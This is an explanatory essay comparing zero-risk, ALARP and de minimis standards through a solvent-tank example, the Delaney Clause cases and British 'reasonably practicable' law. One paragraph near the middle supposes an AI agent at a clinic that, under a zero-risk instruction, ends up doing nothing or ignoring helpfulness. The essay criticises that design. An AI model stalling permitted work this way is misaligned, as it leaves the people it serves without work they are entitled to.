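# ALARP and de minimis risk thresholds as alternatives to zero-risk requirements, and what they offer for AI

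## What do "zero risk", "as low as reasonably practicable" and "de minimis" mean?

"Zero risk", "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and "de minimis" are three standards that lawmakers, regulators or companies can use to decide how much risk an activity may carry. A zero-risk rule forbids an activity if it carries any risk of a named harm, however small. ALARP permits the activity, but whoever runs it must keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. A de minimis rule sets a very low level of risk and lets the decision-maker ignore any risk below it. The name comes from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

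ALARP is mainly a British idea. British safety law has been based on it since the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and most of the definitions below come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The term "de minimis" is more common among toxicologists and American lawyers. Governments and companies now writing safety rules for AI have to choose among the same few kinds of rule.

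### Hazard, risk and whose risk it is

Safety regulators distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which everyday English treats as the same thing. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's new staff, gives the example of water on a staircase. The water is a hazard because somebody could slip on it. The risk combines the likelihood that somebody slips with how badly the fall would hurt them. The same puddle is a much smaller risk in an empty building than on a busy staircase. So "one in a thousand" doesn't describe a risk until somebody specifies what would happen, to whom, and over what period.

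Careful handling can change the risk from a flammable solvent but not the hazard, because the solvent is flammable by nature. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the regulator's general account of how it makes decisions, discusses the storage of flammable substances for this reason. HSE prefers to start from the storage, though one could argue that the chemistry is the "true" hazard, because a company can act on it by holding less of the substance, switching to a safer one, or building a better store.

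Individual risk is the chance, usually per year, that an activity kills a particular person, and it varies greatly from person to person. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (HSE, 1988) gives the example of hang-gliding, where the average risk across the whole nation might be one in twenty million, but that average is no guide to the risk for people who hang-glide. For a factory or a reactor, analysts therefore pick a hypothetical person who lives at a certain distance from the plant. They estimate how often each important kind of failure would happen, what it would release, and how much would reach that person, allowing for the wind and for whether they are indoors. Then they add up the chances of harm from all the failures.

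Societal risk is the chance of accidents that kill many people at once, which analysts express as how often accidents with a given number of deaths occur. For example, HSE's nuclear document reports that chemical accidents with 100 or more deaths happened about once every four years worldwide. Societal risk can rise while individual risk stays the same. If ten thousand houses are built beside a plant instead of ten, the risk to each resident doesn't change, but the worst possible accident is far worse. HSE also observed that people take one event with many deaths more seriously than the same number of deaths scattered over the year, partly because a large accident causes disruption and raises questions of public accountability.

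### How small is one in a million?

HSE has published comparisons to make these numbers easier to grasp. The table combines them with newer rates for deaths at work from HSE (2026). The middle column covers deaths in Britain, or parts of it, over one year, and the right-hand column gives chances of the same size from ordinary life.

| Chance | Who or what carries roughly that risk of death per year | The same odds elsewhere |
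|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | A woman aged 35 to 44, from all causes together (1999) | A 4–4 draw in an English league football match |
| 1 in 10,000 | A worker in farming, forestry or fishing, from an accident at work (2025/26; closer to 1 in 12,000) | A 5–5 draw, which happened once in 10,148 matches |
| 1 in 1 million | Anyone, from a gas fire, gas explosion or carbon monoxide (late 1990s; closer to 1 in 1.5 million) | Picking out one particular grain from a 500-gram bag of sugar |

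These comparisons go out of date. When HSE revised its nuclear document in 1992, it equated 1 in 10,000 with the yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) records 24 road deaths per million people in 2024, or about 1 in 42,000. Work has become safer too, and the average across all industries is now 0.37 deaths per 100,000 workers, or about 1 in 270,000.

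The period matters as much as the number, since a risk of one in a million per year adds up to about 1 in 25,000 over forty years. The comparisons also do not settle what people ought to accept. HSE estimates that someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend runs a risk of about 1 in 100 a year, but the climber chooses that risk, and people demand far lower figures for risks that others impose on them.

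### Four rules for one tank

An invented case shows how the rules differ. A company keeps flammable solvent in a tank beside a street where 100 people live. Its engineers put each resident's chance of dying in an explosion at 1 in 50,000 a year. They could add a vapour detector with an automatic shut-off valve, which would cost £5,000 and halve the chance to 1 in 100,000. Also burying the tank would cost £20 million and reduce the chance to 1 in a million.

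Under a **zero-risk rule**, the company must remove the tank. The improvements don't change this, because a risk of one in a million is still more than zero, so the company has no reason under the rule to buy even the detector.

A **risk limit** forbids only risk above a stated level. HSE's limit for any member of the public near a large industrial plant is 1 in 10,000 a year. The tank's risk is a fifth of that, so a limit alone would let the company leave the tank as it is. The £5,000 detector is again optional, this time because the tank already meets the limit.

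**ALARP** takes the cost of each improvement into account. Over 25 years the detector would prevent, on average, one fortieth of a death (100 people, times 25 years, times a reduction of 1 in 100,000). Burying the tank would prevent slightly less than another fortieth. The detector costs £200,000 for each death averted and the burial nearly £900 million, so the company must fit the detector but need not bury the tank.

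The test here is gross disproportion, which means a safety measure can be left out only if its cost greatly exceeds the value of the risk reduction. This is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, because a measure can cost somewhat more than it is worth and still be compulsory. In the two extreme examples in HSE's guide for staff, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously out of proportion, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not.

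A **de minimis cutoff** is the level of risk below which nobody needs to act. *Risk de minimis*, an entry in the terminology of IUPAC, the international chemistry union, puts the usual figure at a probability below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The entry doesn't give a period, which matters because one in a million over a seventy-year lifetime is seventy times stricter than one in a million per year. The buried tank would fall below a cutoff of 1 in 500,000 a year, but the tank with only a detector would not. The cutoff doesn't determine what the company should do about the tank with a detector, so the company needs another rule for risks above the line.

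ALARP and de minimis both allow some risk to remain, but ALARP depends on what reducing it further would cost, while de minimis depends only on how small the risk is. Suppose the company buries the tank, then learns that a £50 seal would halve the remaining risk. At £40,000 per death averted, the seal is cheap, so ALARP still requires it. A de minimis rule would not, because the risk is already below the cutoff. Conversely, a risk well above any de minimis cutoff can satisfy ALARP if every remaining improvement is ruinously expensive.

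In practice regulators combine the rules. For asbestos, lead and radioactive materials, HSE described a regime that sets a level of exposure nobody may exceed, then requires each employer to reduce exposure below that level as far as is reasonably practicable. Cost counts only in the second step, so the fixed level holds even if meeting it would put the employer out of business. Britain's tolerability framework extends the idea to risk in general. It sets an upper limit, applies ALARP below it, and treats the lowest risks as "broadly acceptable", which means the regulator does not press for further reductions.

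### Why no option has zero risk

HSE wrote in its nuclear document that "there is no such thing as 'nil risk'". A person who stays at home to avoid traffic accidents may die in a house fire or fall off a ladder. HSE added that even a very remote risk is not the same as no risk, because the event could still happen.

HSE pointed out that people who avoid one kind of risk are usually choosing another. HSE's guide for staff acknowledges that stopping an activity removes the risk from that activity. If the company scrapped the tank, the tank could no longer kill anyone, but the factory would still need solvent. Lorries might then bring a small load past the same houses every morning, or a supplier in another town might build a bigger tank.

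A zero-risk rule can mean two things, and each has a problem. If it covers every risk of death that follows from the decision, no option passes, including closing the tank. If it covers only explosions of this tank, closure passes, but the rule leaves out the risk from the lorries. Still, where a much safer substitute is cheap and already on sale, a narrow rule such as a flat ban on the dangerous product may do more good than years of argument about probabilities. The ban works in that case because the substitute carries little risk, which somebody has to check even though the rule does not require it.

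Zero risk is also difficult to prove. HSE accepted that nobody who assesses a reactor can be sure the calculations cover every contingency. The same is true of the tank, so even if its risk were zero, the company could not prove it.

The same problem arises for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, if its instructions put safety before everything else. For example, an agent that maintains a clinic's computers may have to decide whether to install a security update. Installing it has a small chance of knocking out the patient records, and leaving the old software in place has a small chance of letting an attacker in. If the instructions forbid any action that could harm a patient, and waiting counts as an action, the agent has no permitted option. If its designers count only the harm it actively causes, waiting is permitted but almost nothing else is, so the agent does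 nothing. A milder version would have the agent pick the option with the lowest risk and use helpfulness only to break ties. But two options almost never carry exactly the same risk, so helpfulness would almost never affect the choice. Formal rules for such agents can avoid these problems by setting a limit on risk instead of banning it.

### Other terms in the field

The 1974 Act uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), but risk specialists prefer ALARP. HSE regards the two as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting, which requires the correct phrase.

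The dutyholder is the person or organisation legally responsible for controlling a risk. In Britain that is whoever controls the work, usually the employer. For the tank, the company has to show that the cost of burying it would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, rather than the residents having to show that burial would be worth the money.

In some industries the dutyholder must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A British nuclear operator, for example, must produce one that satisfies the inspectors. HSE may require a safety case to show that the precautions meet the ALARP standard, though it expects that operators can often do this by showing that they follow established good practice.

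The residual risk is the risk that remains after the safety measures are in place. For the tank with its detector, that is 1 in 100,000 a year for each resident. HSE wants dutyholders to keep monitoring their controls in case the risk changes. It also tells its staff that some harm will happen even where every risk is ALARP, which it calls an "uncomfortable thought". An explosion would therefore not by itself prove that the company had broken the law.

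ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", is the corresponding principle in radiation protection worldwide. Nuclear operators must stay under the maximum dose and then keep trying to lower doses further (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). The scientific basis is the linear no-threshold model, in which every extra dose adds a proportionate risk of cancer. If the model is right, any dose limit above zero still leaves some risk to reduce.

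The United States is now moving away from ALARA. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reported in July that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes to drop the principle after fifty years, and that the Energy Department has already stopped using it. The commission would keep the dose limits but replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which protective measures become stricter as workers' doses approach the limit. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change was meant to remove ambiguity and would not lower safety standards. ALARA is ambiguous, since "reasonably" requires a judgement in every case and a dose limit does not. But the change would also remove the general duty to do better than the limit, which was the only reason to buy the £5,000 detector in the tank example.

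## What happened when the law demanded zero risk?

The best-known zero-risk rule in American law is the Delaney Clause of 1958. It bars any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however little of it people eat and however useful it is. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether an additive causes cancer, and if it does, the agency must ban the additive. Congress extended the rule to colour additives in 1960 and, in a modified form, to animal drugs in 1968.

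Congressman James Delaney of New York proposed the clause partly because the FDA had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to be a carcinogen, in food. He told Congress that this decision had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked", as quoted in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a federal appeals court ruling on the clause by the Ninth Circuit. The FDA thought the clause unnecessary because its own bill already barred any additive not shown to be harmless. But according to *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Turner, 1998), a history by a lawyer who defends the clause, the Eisenhower administration gave way shortly before the House debate to calm public fears.

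The zero-risk rule also had a scientific argument behind it. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, told Congress in 1960 that scientists could judge whether a substance gave test animals cancer, but had no basis for setting a safe dose of one that did. He added that people already took in some carcinogens unavoidably, which made it more important not to add others on purpose. If scientists ever learned to set safe doses, the administration would ask Congress to change the law.

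### How an unchanged rule became stricter

The wording of the clause hardly changed, but it could apply to far more substances as scientists identified more carcinogens. In 1958 they knew of four substances that cause cancer in humans. By 1978 they knew of 37, and of more than 500 that cause it in animals. These are the cosmetics industry's figures, cited in an earlier appeals court ruling, *Public Citizen v. Young* (D.C. Circuit, 1987). The industry's list of animal carcinogens included vitamins C and D, calcium and protein.

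Part of the reason is how toxicologists test for cancer. Suppose an additive gives cancer to 1 person in 100,000. A laboratory that fed a human-sized dose to 500 rats as sensitive as people would have about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing even one extra tumour. Toxicologists therefore use the "maximum tolerated dose", the most the animals can take without dying of other toxic effects. This reveals weak carcinogens that a low-dose test would miss, but it doesn't show how dangerous a trace is to a person. Under the Delaney Clause, a positive test is still enough to ban the additive.

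Chemists also became better at finding traces. As the D.C. Circuit pointed out, tiny amounts of any bottle's material will migrate into the drink, so a sensitive enough instrument will always find something. The effect is clearest in the rule for animal drugs, which allows a carcinogenic drug only if an approved test finds no residue in the meat. Suppose the meat contains five parts per billion of the drug and the approved test can't detect less than one part per million. The drug is then legal, but if the FDA adopts a test a thousand times more sensitive, it becomes illegal, though the meat is no more dangerous.

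The Justice Department's *Brief For The Federal Respondents In Opposition*, filed with the Supreme Court in March 1988, argued that Congress had probably not foreseen any of this. The D.C. Circuit was less sure. Witnesses in 1960 had warned the House committee that eggs, milk and coffee might contain carcinogens, and the committee kept the clause anyway. The food law also exempts ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe, which may protect many ordinary foods.

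Officials looked for ways around the rule when it threatened something people wanted. When the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977, Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Two years later the FDA and the Department of Agriculture asked whether they could phase out nitrite, a meat preservative, if it proved to cause cancer. The attorney general replied that only Congress could permit its continued use. But the FDA did approve Green No. 5, a dye containing traces of a carcinogenic impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in animals, and an appeals court agreed in 1984.

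### Two dyes

In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics applied to the skin, even though both caused cancer in animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated how cancer risk varied with dose and how much dye people absorbed. They put the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red one. The FDA called such risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk".

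The panel's estimates imply that if all of the roughly 240 million Americans had used the orange dye for life, there would have been about a 1 in 80 chance of even one case of cancer among them. The same use of the red dye would have caused about 27 cases over a lifetime, or one every three years. The Justice Department wrote that in all likelihood nobody would ever get cancer from these dyes. That claim is more plausible for the orange dye than for the red, although the panel's assumptions were meant to overstate both risks and many people would never have used either dye.

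The FDA argued that the clause contained an unwritten de minimis exception, since American courts usually assume that Congress doesn't want agencies to impose burdens that achieve nothing. It proposed to exempt any additive with a lifetime risk below one in a million. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. It argued that the size of the risks was irrelevant under the law, though it didn't dispute that they were tiny.

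The D.C. Circuit accepted that the risks were trivial. It noted that eating one peanut with the permitted amount of a natural mould toxin every 250 days carries nine times the risk of the red dye. But it ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", because it found that the law allowed no exception. Congress had told the FDA to weigh factors such as how much of a dye people would consume when judging every other danger, but to reject any dye that causes cancer. The House committee had considered letting scientists approve minute amounts of a carcinogen, and had rejected the idea because it would weaken the cancer clause.

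The FDA also argued that a dye with a trivial risk does not "induce cancer" in the legal sense. The court replied that this was the same question in another form. The agency had already found that both dyes caused cancer in animals, and it could not use the small risk to people to undo that finding.

The court also recognised that the clause could make people less safe. The strict rule covered only cancer, so a manufacturer barred from using a dye with a cancer risk of 1 in 20 million might switch to one that was poisonous in some other way, with a risk of 1 in 10 million. The second dye would be legal but twice as dangerous. As far as the judges could tell, nobody had pointed this out to Congress. They said the time for Congress to reconsider the clause "may well have arrived", but that a court could not do so in its place.

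### Four pesticides and a paradox

The D.C. Circuit had ruled only on dyes, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, could still claim a de minimis exception for food additives. It used the exception to allow residues of four pesticides that it had found to cause cancer (benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin) in foods such as raisins, tomato products and mint oil. In *Les v. Reilly*, the Ninth Circuit rejected the exception and set aside the EPA's decision.

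Pesticides raised a further problem because the law treated raw and processed food differently. EPA could permit some residue of a carcinogenic pesticide on a raw crop if the benefits justified it. That residue could legally remain in processed food as long as its concentration stayed within the raw-crop limit. If processing pushed the concentration above that limit, the law classified the residue as a food additive, and the Delaney Clause banned it.

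One hypothetical tomato pesticide gives consumers a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, but cooking destroys most of it, so tomato paste contains less than the limit for raw tomatoes. Another has a risk of only 1 in 50 million, but it stays behind when the water boils off, so the paste exceeds that limit. The law could allow the first but had to ban the second, although the first was 500 times as dangerous.

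A 1987 study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, named this problem the "Delaney Paradox". EPA's more lenient treatment of older pesticides could make the problem worse. EPA had approved the four pesticides before it had evidence that they caused cancer, and it left the approvals in place afterward. Under a strict reading of the clause, a new pesticide with similar evidence against it could not be approved, even if it was safer than the old one it would replace.

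EPA policy also extended the effects to fresh food. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, if a pesticide could not lawfully remain in processed food, EPA was supposed to cancel its residue limit for the raw crop too. A ban on residues in tomato paste could therefore stop farmers from using the pesticide on any tomatoes. The president of the American Farm Bureau told senators that a "Delaney disaster" had begun, but a spokesman for the bureau's California branch said farmers could probably find substitutes for the four pesticides (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

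Turner denies any paradox. The law held processed food to the same limit as raw food, and Turner considers this a sensible compromise that EPA misunderstood. The agency could have avoided most bans by raising the limit for the raw crop. Manufacturers could also change how they processed the food. In 1994, EPA decided that mancozeb on raisins did not need a special approval, because producers now washed the raisins, which left less mancozeb on them than on the grapes.

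This is a good reply to the farmers who predicted disaster, but it doesn't solve the problem in the tomato example. Raising the raw limit would save the safer pesticide only by permitting more residue on fresh tomatoes, and it would do nothing about the dangerous one. The paradox arose because the legal test was whether a residue became more concentrated, which has little to do with how many people it harms.

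### The compromise of 1996

Congress removed the paradox with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which passed the House by 417 votes to 0. The Act took all pesticide residues out of the legal definition of a food additive, so the Delaney Clause no longer applied to them. Residues in raw and processed food now had to meet the same standard, a "reasonable certainty of no harm". For cancer, a report accompanying the bill interpreted this as a lifetime risk of no more than one in a million. The Act also added a tenfold safety margin for infants and children, and required EPA to consider how residues might act together.

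Under the new standard, the tomato pesticide with a risk of 1 in 100,000 fails and the one with a risk of 1 in 50 million passes, which reverses the earlier result. The Act was therefore looser than the old law for some processed foods and stricter for many raw ones.

The Delaney Clause still applied to other food additives, dyes and animal drugs, although newspapers reported that Congress had abolished it. A separate bill to replace it with a "negligible risk" standard for these uses never came to a vote.

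Some campaigners thought the compromise gave away too much. Food and Water, a Vermont group, said the bill would keep 35 pesticides in use that were about to become illegal. It also objected to losing a simple demand, since "No Cancer" makes a better slogan than "A Little Bit of Cancer". The National Campaign for Pesticide Policy Reform, a coalition, supported the bill but was uneasy that EPA could sometimes weigh a carcinogenic pesticide's benefits against its risks.

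Turner doubted that anyone could measure a risk of one in a million, especially for several chemicals in the same diet. If all of the roughly 270 million Americans in 1996 had consumed one pesticide at the one-in-a-million limit, about 270 would have developed cancer from it over their lifetimes. Turner asked how many such cases the law allowed for each pesticide, but the Act did not give a number.

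### Red No. 3

The clause still binds the FDA. In January 2025 the agency revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in food and medicines (Federal Register, 2025). Consumer and health groups had petitioned for the ban, citing experiments from the 1980s in which high doses caused thyroid tumours in male rats. The approval ends on 15 January 2027 for food and 18 January 2028 for medicines.

The FDA did not think the dye was dangerous. It found that the tumours came from a hormonal effect to which rodents are much more sensitive than people, and that studies showed no cancer in mice, gerbils, dogs or female rats. It estimated that the heaviest consumers take in 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The dose with no observed effect on the rats' thyroid hormones was more than 100 times higher, at 35.8 milligrams. The agency concluded that Red No. 3 met the ordinary safety standard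 of "a reasonable certainty of no harm", the same phrase Congress had chosen for pesticides in 1996. It banned the dye anyway "as a matter of law", because the dye had caused cancer in an animal.

When a commenter asked about alternatives, the FDA replied that it had no discretion to consider them. So it did not have to check whether the dyes that replace Red No. 3 are safer, which is the problem the judges noticed in 1987.

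An absolute rule can also take a long time to have any effect. The FDA concluded in 1990 that Red No. 3 caused cancer in rats and ended its use in cosmetics that year, but left a separate approval for food and medicines in place for another 35 years.

The latest ban under the clause has a similar gap. In November, the FDA (2026) announced that it would revoke approval for methylene chloride, a solvent that causes cancer in laboratory animals, in the inks used to mark fruit and vegetables. But manufacturers may still use it to decaffeinate coffee while the FDA considers a separate petition (Brown, 2026, *FDA Revokes Some Methylene Chloride Use, But Decaf Decision Still Pending*).

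### The case for a flat ban

Defenders of the Delaney Clause can accept that it sometimes bans harmless things and still argue that regulators would make worse mistakes if they had more freedom. Their argument depends partly on how far anyone can trust an estimate of risk. Scientists derived the figure of one in 19 billion from animals given enormous doses, using assumptions to estimate what a trace amount would do to humans. The D.C. Circuit observed that the choice of assumptions is partly a matter of policy. A company with money at stake can hire experts to argue for assumptions that lower the estimate, but under the clause that argument is useless because the size of the risk doesn't matter.

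Turner also likes that the clause leaves scientists to decide whether a chemical causes cancer and elected politicians to decide whether the public should accept it. Turner thinks the FDA did badly where it had to judge safety case by case. The agency wrote to 900 scientists to draw up its first list of ingredients generally recognised as safe, and only 194 endorsed the whole list. It also dismissed complaints about several substances, including the sweetener cyclamate, that it later had to act against.

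The public also loses little from a mistaken ban when the product has little value or safer alternatives are available. Delaney said that food colours had no value "except so-called eye appeal", and another member of Congress was happy to give up a few shades of lipstick. This argument was sensible in 1960, when nobody could say how dangerous a small dose was. It is weaker for Red No. 3, because by 2025 the FDA had a good idea of the danger but the law prevented it from using that knowledge.

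A flat ban makes lobbying harder but doesn't prevent it. Companies still dispute whether a chemical causes cancer at all. Opponents of the Red No. 3 ban, for example, argued that the rats had received too high a dose, though the FDA rejected that argument. Lobbyists can also go to Congress, where a change to the law at least requires a public vote. Congress blocked a ban on saccharin within the year and took pesticides out of the clause four years after *Les v. Reilly*. It has never made an exception for a dye with a trivial risk, perhaps because few voters would notice if one disappeared.

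## What does the duty to do what is "reasonably practicable" require?

The phrase "reasonably practicable" was already in British mining law in 1911, but regulators interpret it using a later court case about a miner's death. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in Wales, was walking along an underground roadway when a mass of rock fell from the side and killed him. The wall was hard clay that looked sound, so nobody had propped or lined it. Behind the surface was a slippery fault, which miners call a "glassy slant", where a fossilised tree had not bonded with the surrounding rock.

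The claim against the National Coal Board, the state body that ran Britain's mines, reached the Court of Appeal in 1949. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travling road secure, and a hidden fault was no excuse. To avoid paying damages, the owner had to prove that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable. The Board argued that if this roadway needed support, so did every roadway in every mine, and supporting them all would cost too much. The court answered that the Board had to support only the roadways that needed it.

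Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible", so an owner doesn't have to do everything that engineers could do. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and has a defence only on proving that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, with the risk insignificant by comparison. Asquith added that the owner must do this weighing before the accident.

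According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a legal charity's summary of the case, the Board's officials had never considered whether they could support this roadway, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support. The Board had the burden of proof, so the missing evidence counted against it.

### The duty in the 1974 Act

The 1974 Act extended the idea beyond mines to all employers. Under section 2, an employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of all employees so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 creates a similar duty towards anyone else the business might harm, such as people who live nearby.

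Breaching these duties is a crime. Elliott and Appleby, two lawyers who object to the gross-disproportion test, point out that courts could originally punish it only with a fine, but since 2009 have also been able to imprison individuals for up to two years. Exposing people to a risk is enough for a prosecution, even if no accident has happened.

Under section 40 of the Act, once the prosecution has proved that the employer exposed somebody to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This is unusual in criminal law, where the prosecution normally has to prove everything. But the employer only has to prove this on the balance of probabilities, and it knows best which precautions it considered and what they would have cost. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had already put the same burden on employers in civil claims under older factory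 law.

The duty covers only material risks, meaning those that any reasonable person would notice and guard against. Prosecutors must show that such a risk existed. In a 2008 case that the UK Supreme Court later quoted, Lord Hope said that Parliament was not thinking of risks that are "trivial or fanciful", and that the law does not aim at a workplace entirely free of risk. The requirement of a material risk works a little like a de minimis rule, but it has no numerical threshold.

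### The European challenge

The European Commission thought the British duty was too weak because employers could avoid responsibility by proving that the cost of a precaution would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. A European directive of 1989 required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", without mentioning practicability. Its preamble said that governments should not subordinate safety to purely economic considerations. The Commission complained to Britain in 1997 and took it to court in 2005.

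In the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the Commission conceded that employers need not provide a risk-free workplace, and even that an employer might find some risks too small to need any precautions. But it wanted the employer to remain responsible if an accident followed, unless the cause was something like an unforeseeable event outside the employer's control. The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether an employer who had taken every reasonable precaution should still be responsible for the remaining risk.

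The court dismissed the case. It found that the directive did not require employers to be liable without fault. It also found that the Commission had never explained what the duty of prevention required, apart from liability after an accident, and so could not show that the British duty fell short of it.

Britain's victory was narrow, because the judges held only that the Commission had failed to prove its case, without approving the British wording. Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the court, had also wanted the case dismissed but took a less favourable view of clauses like Britain's. McDonald warned in the New Law Journal that the judgment might not end the matter. Britain has since left the European Union.

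### How a company decides

To meet the duty, a company begins by listing its options. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says the list should start with the safest option and include partial measures and combinations of measures. Removing a hazard is better than reducing it, and reducing it is better than controlling it. For example, a company might replace a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that doesn't burn.

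The company then looks for relevant good practice, meaning precautions that the regulator already accepts as satisfying the law in similar circumstances. This settles most decisions. Regulators, employers and unions weighed the risks and costs when they agreed on the precautions, so the company doesn't have to weigh them again, but it does have to check that the precautions are up to date and fit its own case.

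ONR ranks the sources of good practice by how much weight a court would probably give them. Approved codes of practice come first because they have a special status in law. Regulators' guidance comes next, followed by other written standards and then the unwritten practices of an industry. None is binding in the way the duty is, and a company may use a different method if it can show that people will be at least as safe.

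Good practice can be less strict than best practice. If a few companies adopt a stricter standard, perhaps because they promised it to their staff, HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce it on others until HSE has evaluated it. A company that has gone beyond good practice may also return to it.

Official standards can lag behind the evidence, as they did for factory noise. The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) concerned a woman who had worked in a Nottinghamshire factory since 1971. Her employer had kept to the 90-decibel limit recommended in a 1972 government code, but noise of between 85 and 90 decibels had damaged her hearing.

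The judges held, by three votes to two, that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when a proposed European directive made a lower limit widely known. They allowed two more years to introduce ear protection. Two other companies had understood the danger by 1983, so they had to act from 1985. The dissenting judges thought that all the employers should have recognised the danger from material available by 1976, and could have supplied ear protectors at little cost. The majority's view protected employers who followed the code from liability for more than a decade, while some of their workers were losing their hearing.

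Good practice helps less with a new or unusual technology, because nobody has yet agreed what counts as good practice for it. The company should follow whatever does apply, then answer ONR's two questions: what more could it do, and why shouldn't it? The answers are often obvious without any calculation.

The company must adopt every measure that passes, alone or in combination. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of major industrial hazards, rules out accepting a less protective option merely because it is much cheaper. But the company may subtract any new risk that a measure creates from the risk it removes. Replacing a large tank with drums, for instance, would make the neighbours safer but put the workers who change the drums in more danger.

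An older plant may not have to meet the standard for a new one, since rebuilding costs more than building to that standard from the start. Its owner must still look for partial upgrades. ONR may also accept that an improvement isn't worthwhile because a plant will soon close, but only if the closing date is irrevocable and typically no more than ten years away.

### Why ability to pay does not count

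The "sacrifice" in Asquith's scales is the cost of the precaution, however rich or poor the company is. In *R v Howe* (1999), a leading case on fines for safety offences, the Court of Appeal held that a company's size and financial strength cannot affect the care it must take. Otherwise workers at small companies would be in more danger than workers at large ones. The British government made the same point to the European Court of Justice, and ONR holds every dutyholder to the same standard.

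Suppose two companies own identical solvent tanks, and one of them is nearly bankrupt. Both must buy the £5,000 detector. If the poorer company can't afford the detector, it must stop using the tank. Without this rule, a corporate group could weaken its duties by putting its most dangerous plant into a subsidiary with very little money.

Lost income counts as a cost if the precaution causes it. A power station that has to shut down while engineers fit a new valve can include the lost profit in the cost of the valve. If the station was going to shut down for maintenance anyway, it can include only the extra days. The company must also subtract some of the savings a measure brings, such as a lower bill for replacing equipment.

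Elliott and Appleby accept that the reasoning in *Howe* also covers public bodies, but they think this leads to an absurd result. Parliament sets the National Health Service's budget, and safety law could then require a hospital to spend money that Parliament has decided not to give it. They would base required safety spending on the available budget. The body that decides which treatments the health service should buy already works in a similar way. This would make spending on safety more consistent with spending on treatment, but a budget cut would then reduce the protection that hospital staff could legally demand.

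### The calculation

When judgement alone can't settle the matter, the company can express both sides in money. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft from the files of Britain's pipeline operators, summarises HSE's view of how to do so. A measure is not worth doing if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds the disproportion factor. For a measure that prevents fatal accidents, this means the company must adopt it if:

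**cost < disproportion factor × reduction in the yearly chance of an accident × lives lost per accident × value of preventing a fatality × years of operation**

The value of preventing a fatality comes largely from studies of what people will pay for small improvements in their own safety. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £25 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Their combined payments would prevent one death on average, so the value would be £2.5 million. This value is not the compensation due for a death, or what anybody would spend to rescue a particular person.

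In its note for major-hazard inspectors, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, and Elliott and Appleby later quoted the Department for Transport's figure of £1.5 million. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE assumes that people value safety more as they become richer, so the figure should rise with income per head as well as with prices. By that method it would be roughly £2.5 million today.

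For the solvent tank, the detector would prevent one fortieth of a death over 25 years, which is worth £62,500. It costs only £5,000, so the company would have to buy it even without a disproportion factor. Burying the tank would bring a further benefit of about £56,000 but cost £20 million, more than 350 times as much, which is far above any factor that HSE uses. The factor matters for measures whose costs exceed their benefits by less. If burial cost £200,000, the ratio would be about 3.6, so the company would have to bury the tank under a factor of 10 but not under a factor of 2.

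### An explosion at a chemical plant

In HSE's published example, a process at a plant could explode, killing 20 people and injuring 340 others. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE calculated how much the company should be prepared to spend to remove the risk completely. The table gives HSE's original figures, and its last column recalculates the benefits on the assumption that the value of each kind of harm has risen as much as the value of preventing a fatality.

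| Harm | People affected | HSE's value per person | Benefit over 25 years | Benefit at today's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 | £12,500 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 | £3,875 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 | £959 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 | £28 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 | about £17,400 |

The benefit is small because the explosion has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening over 25 years. Preventing it would save an average of 0.005 lives. HSE thought that a factor above 10 was unlikely here and concluded that the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. At today's values, the limit would be about £174,000.

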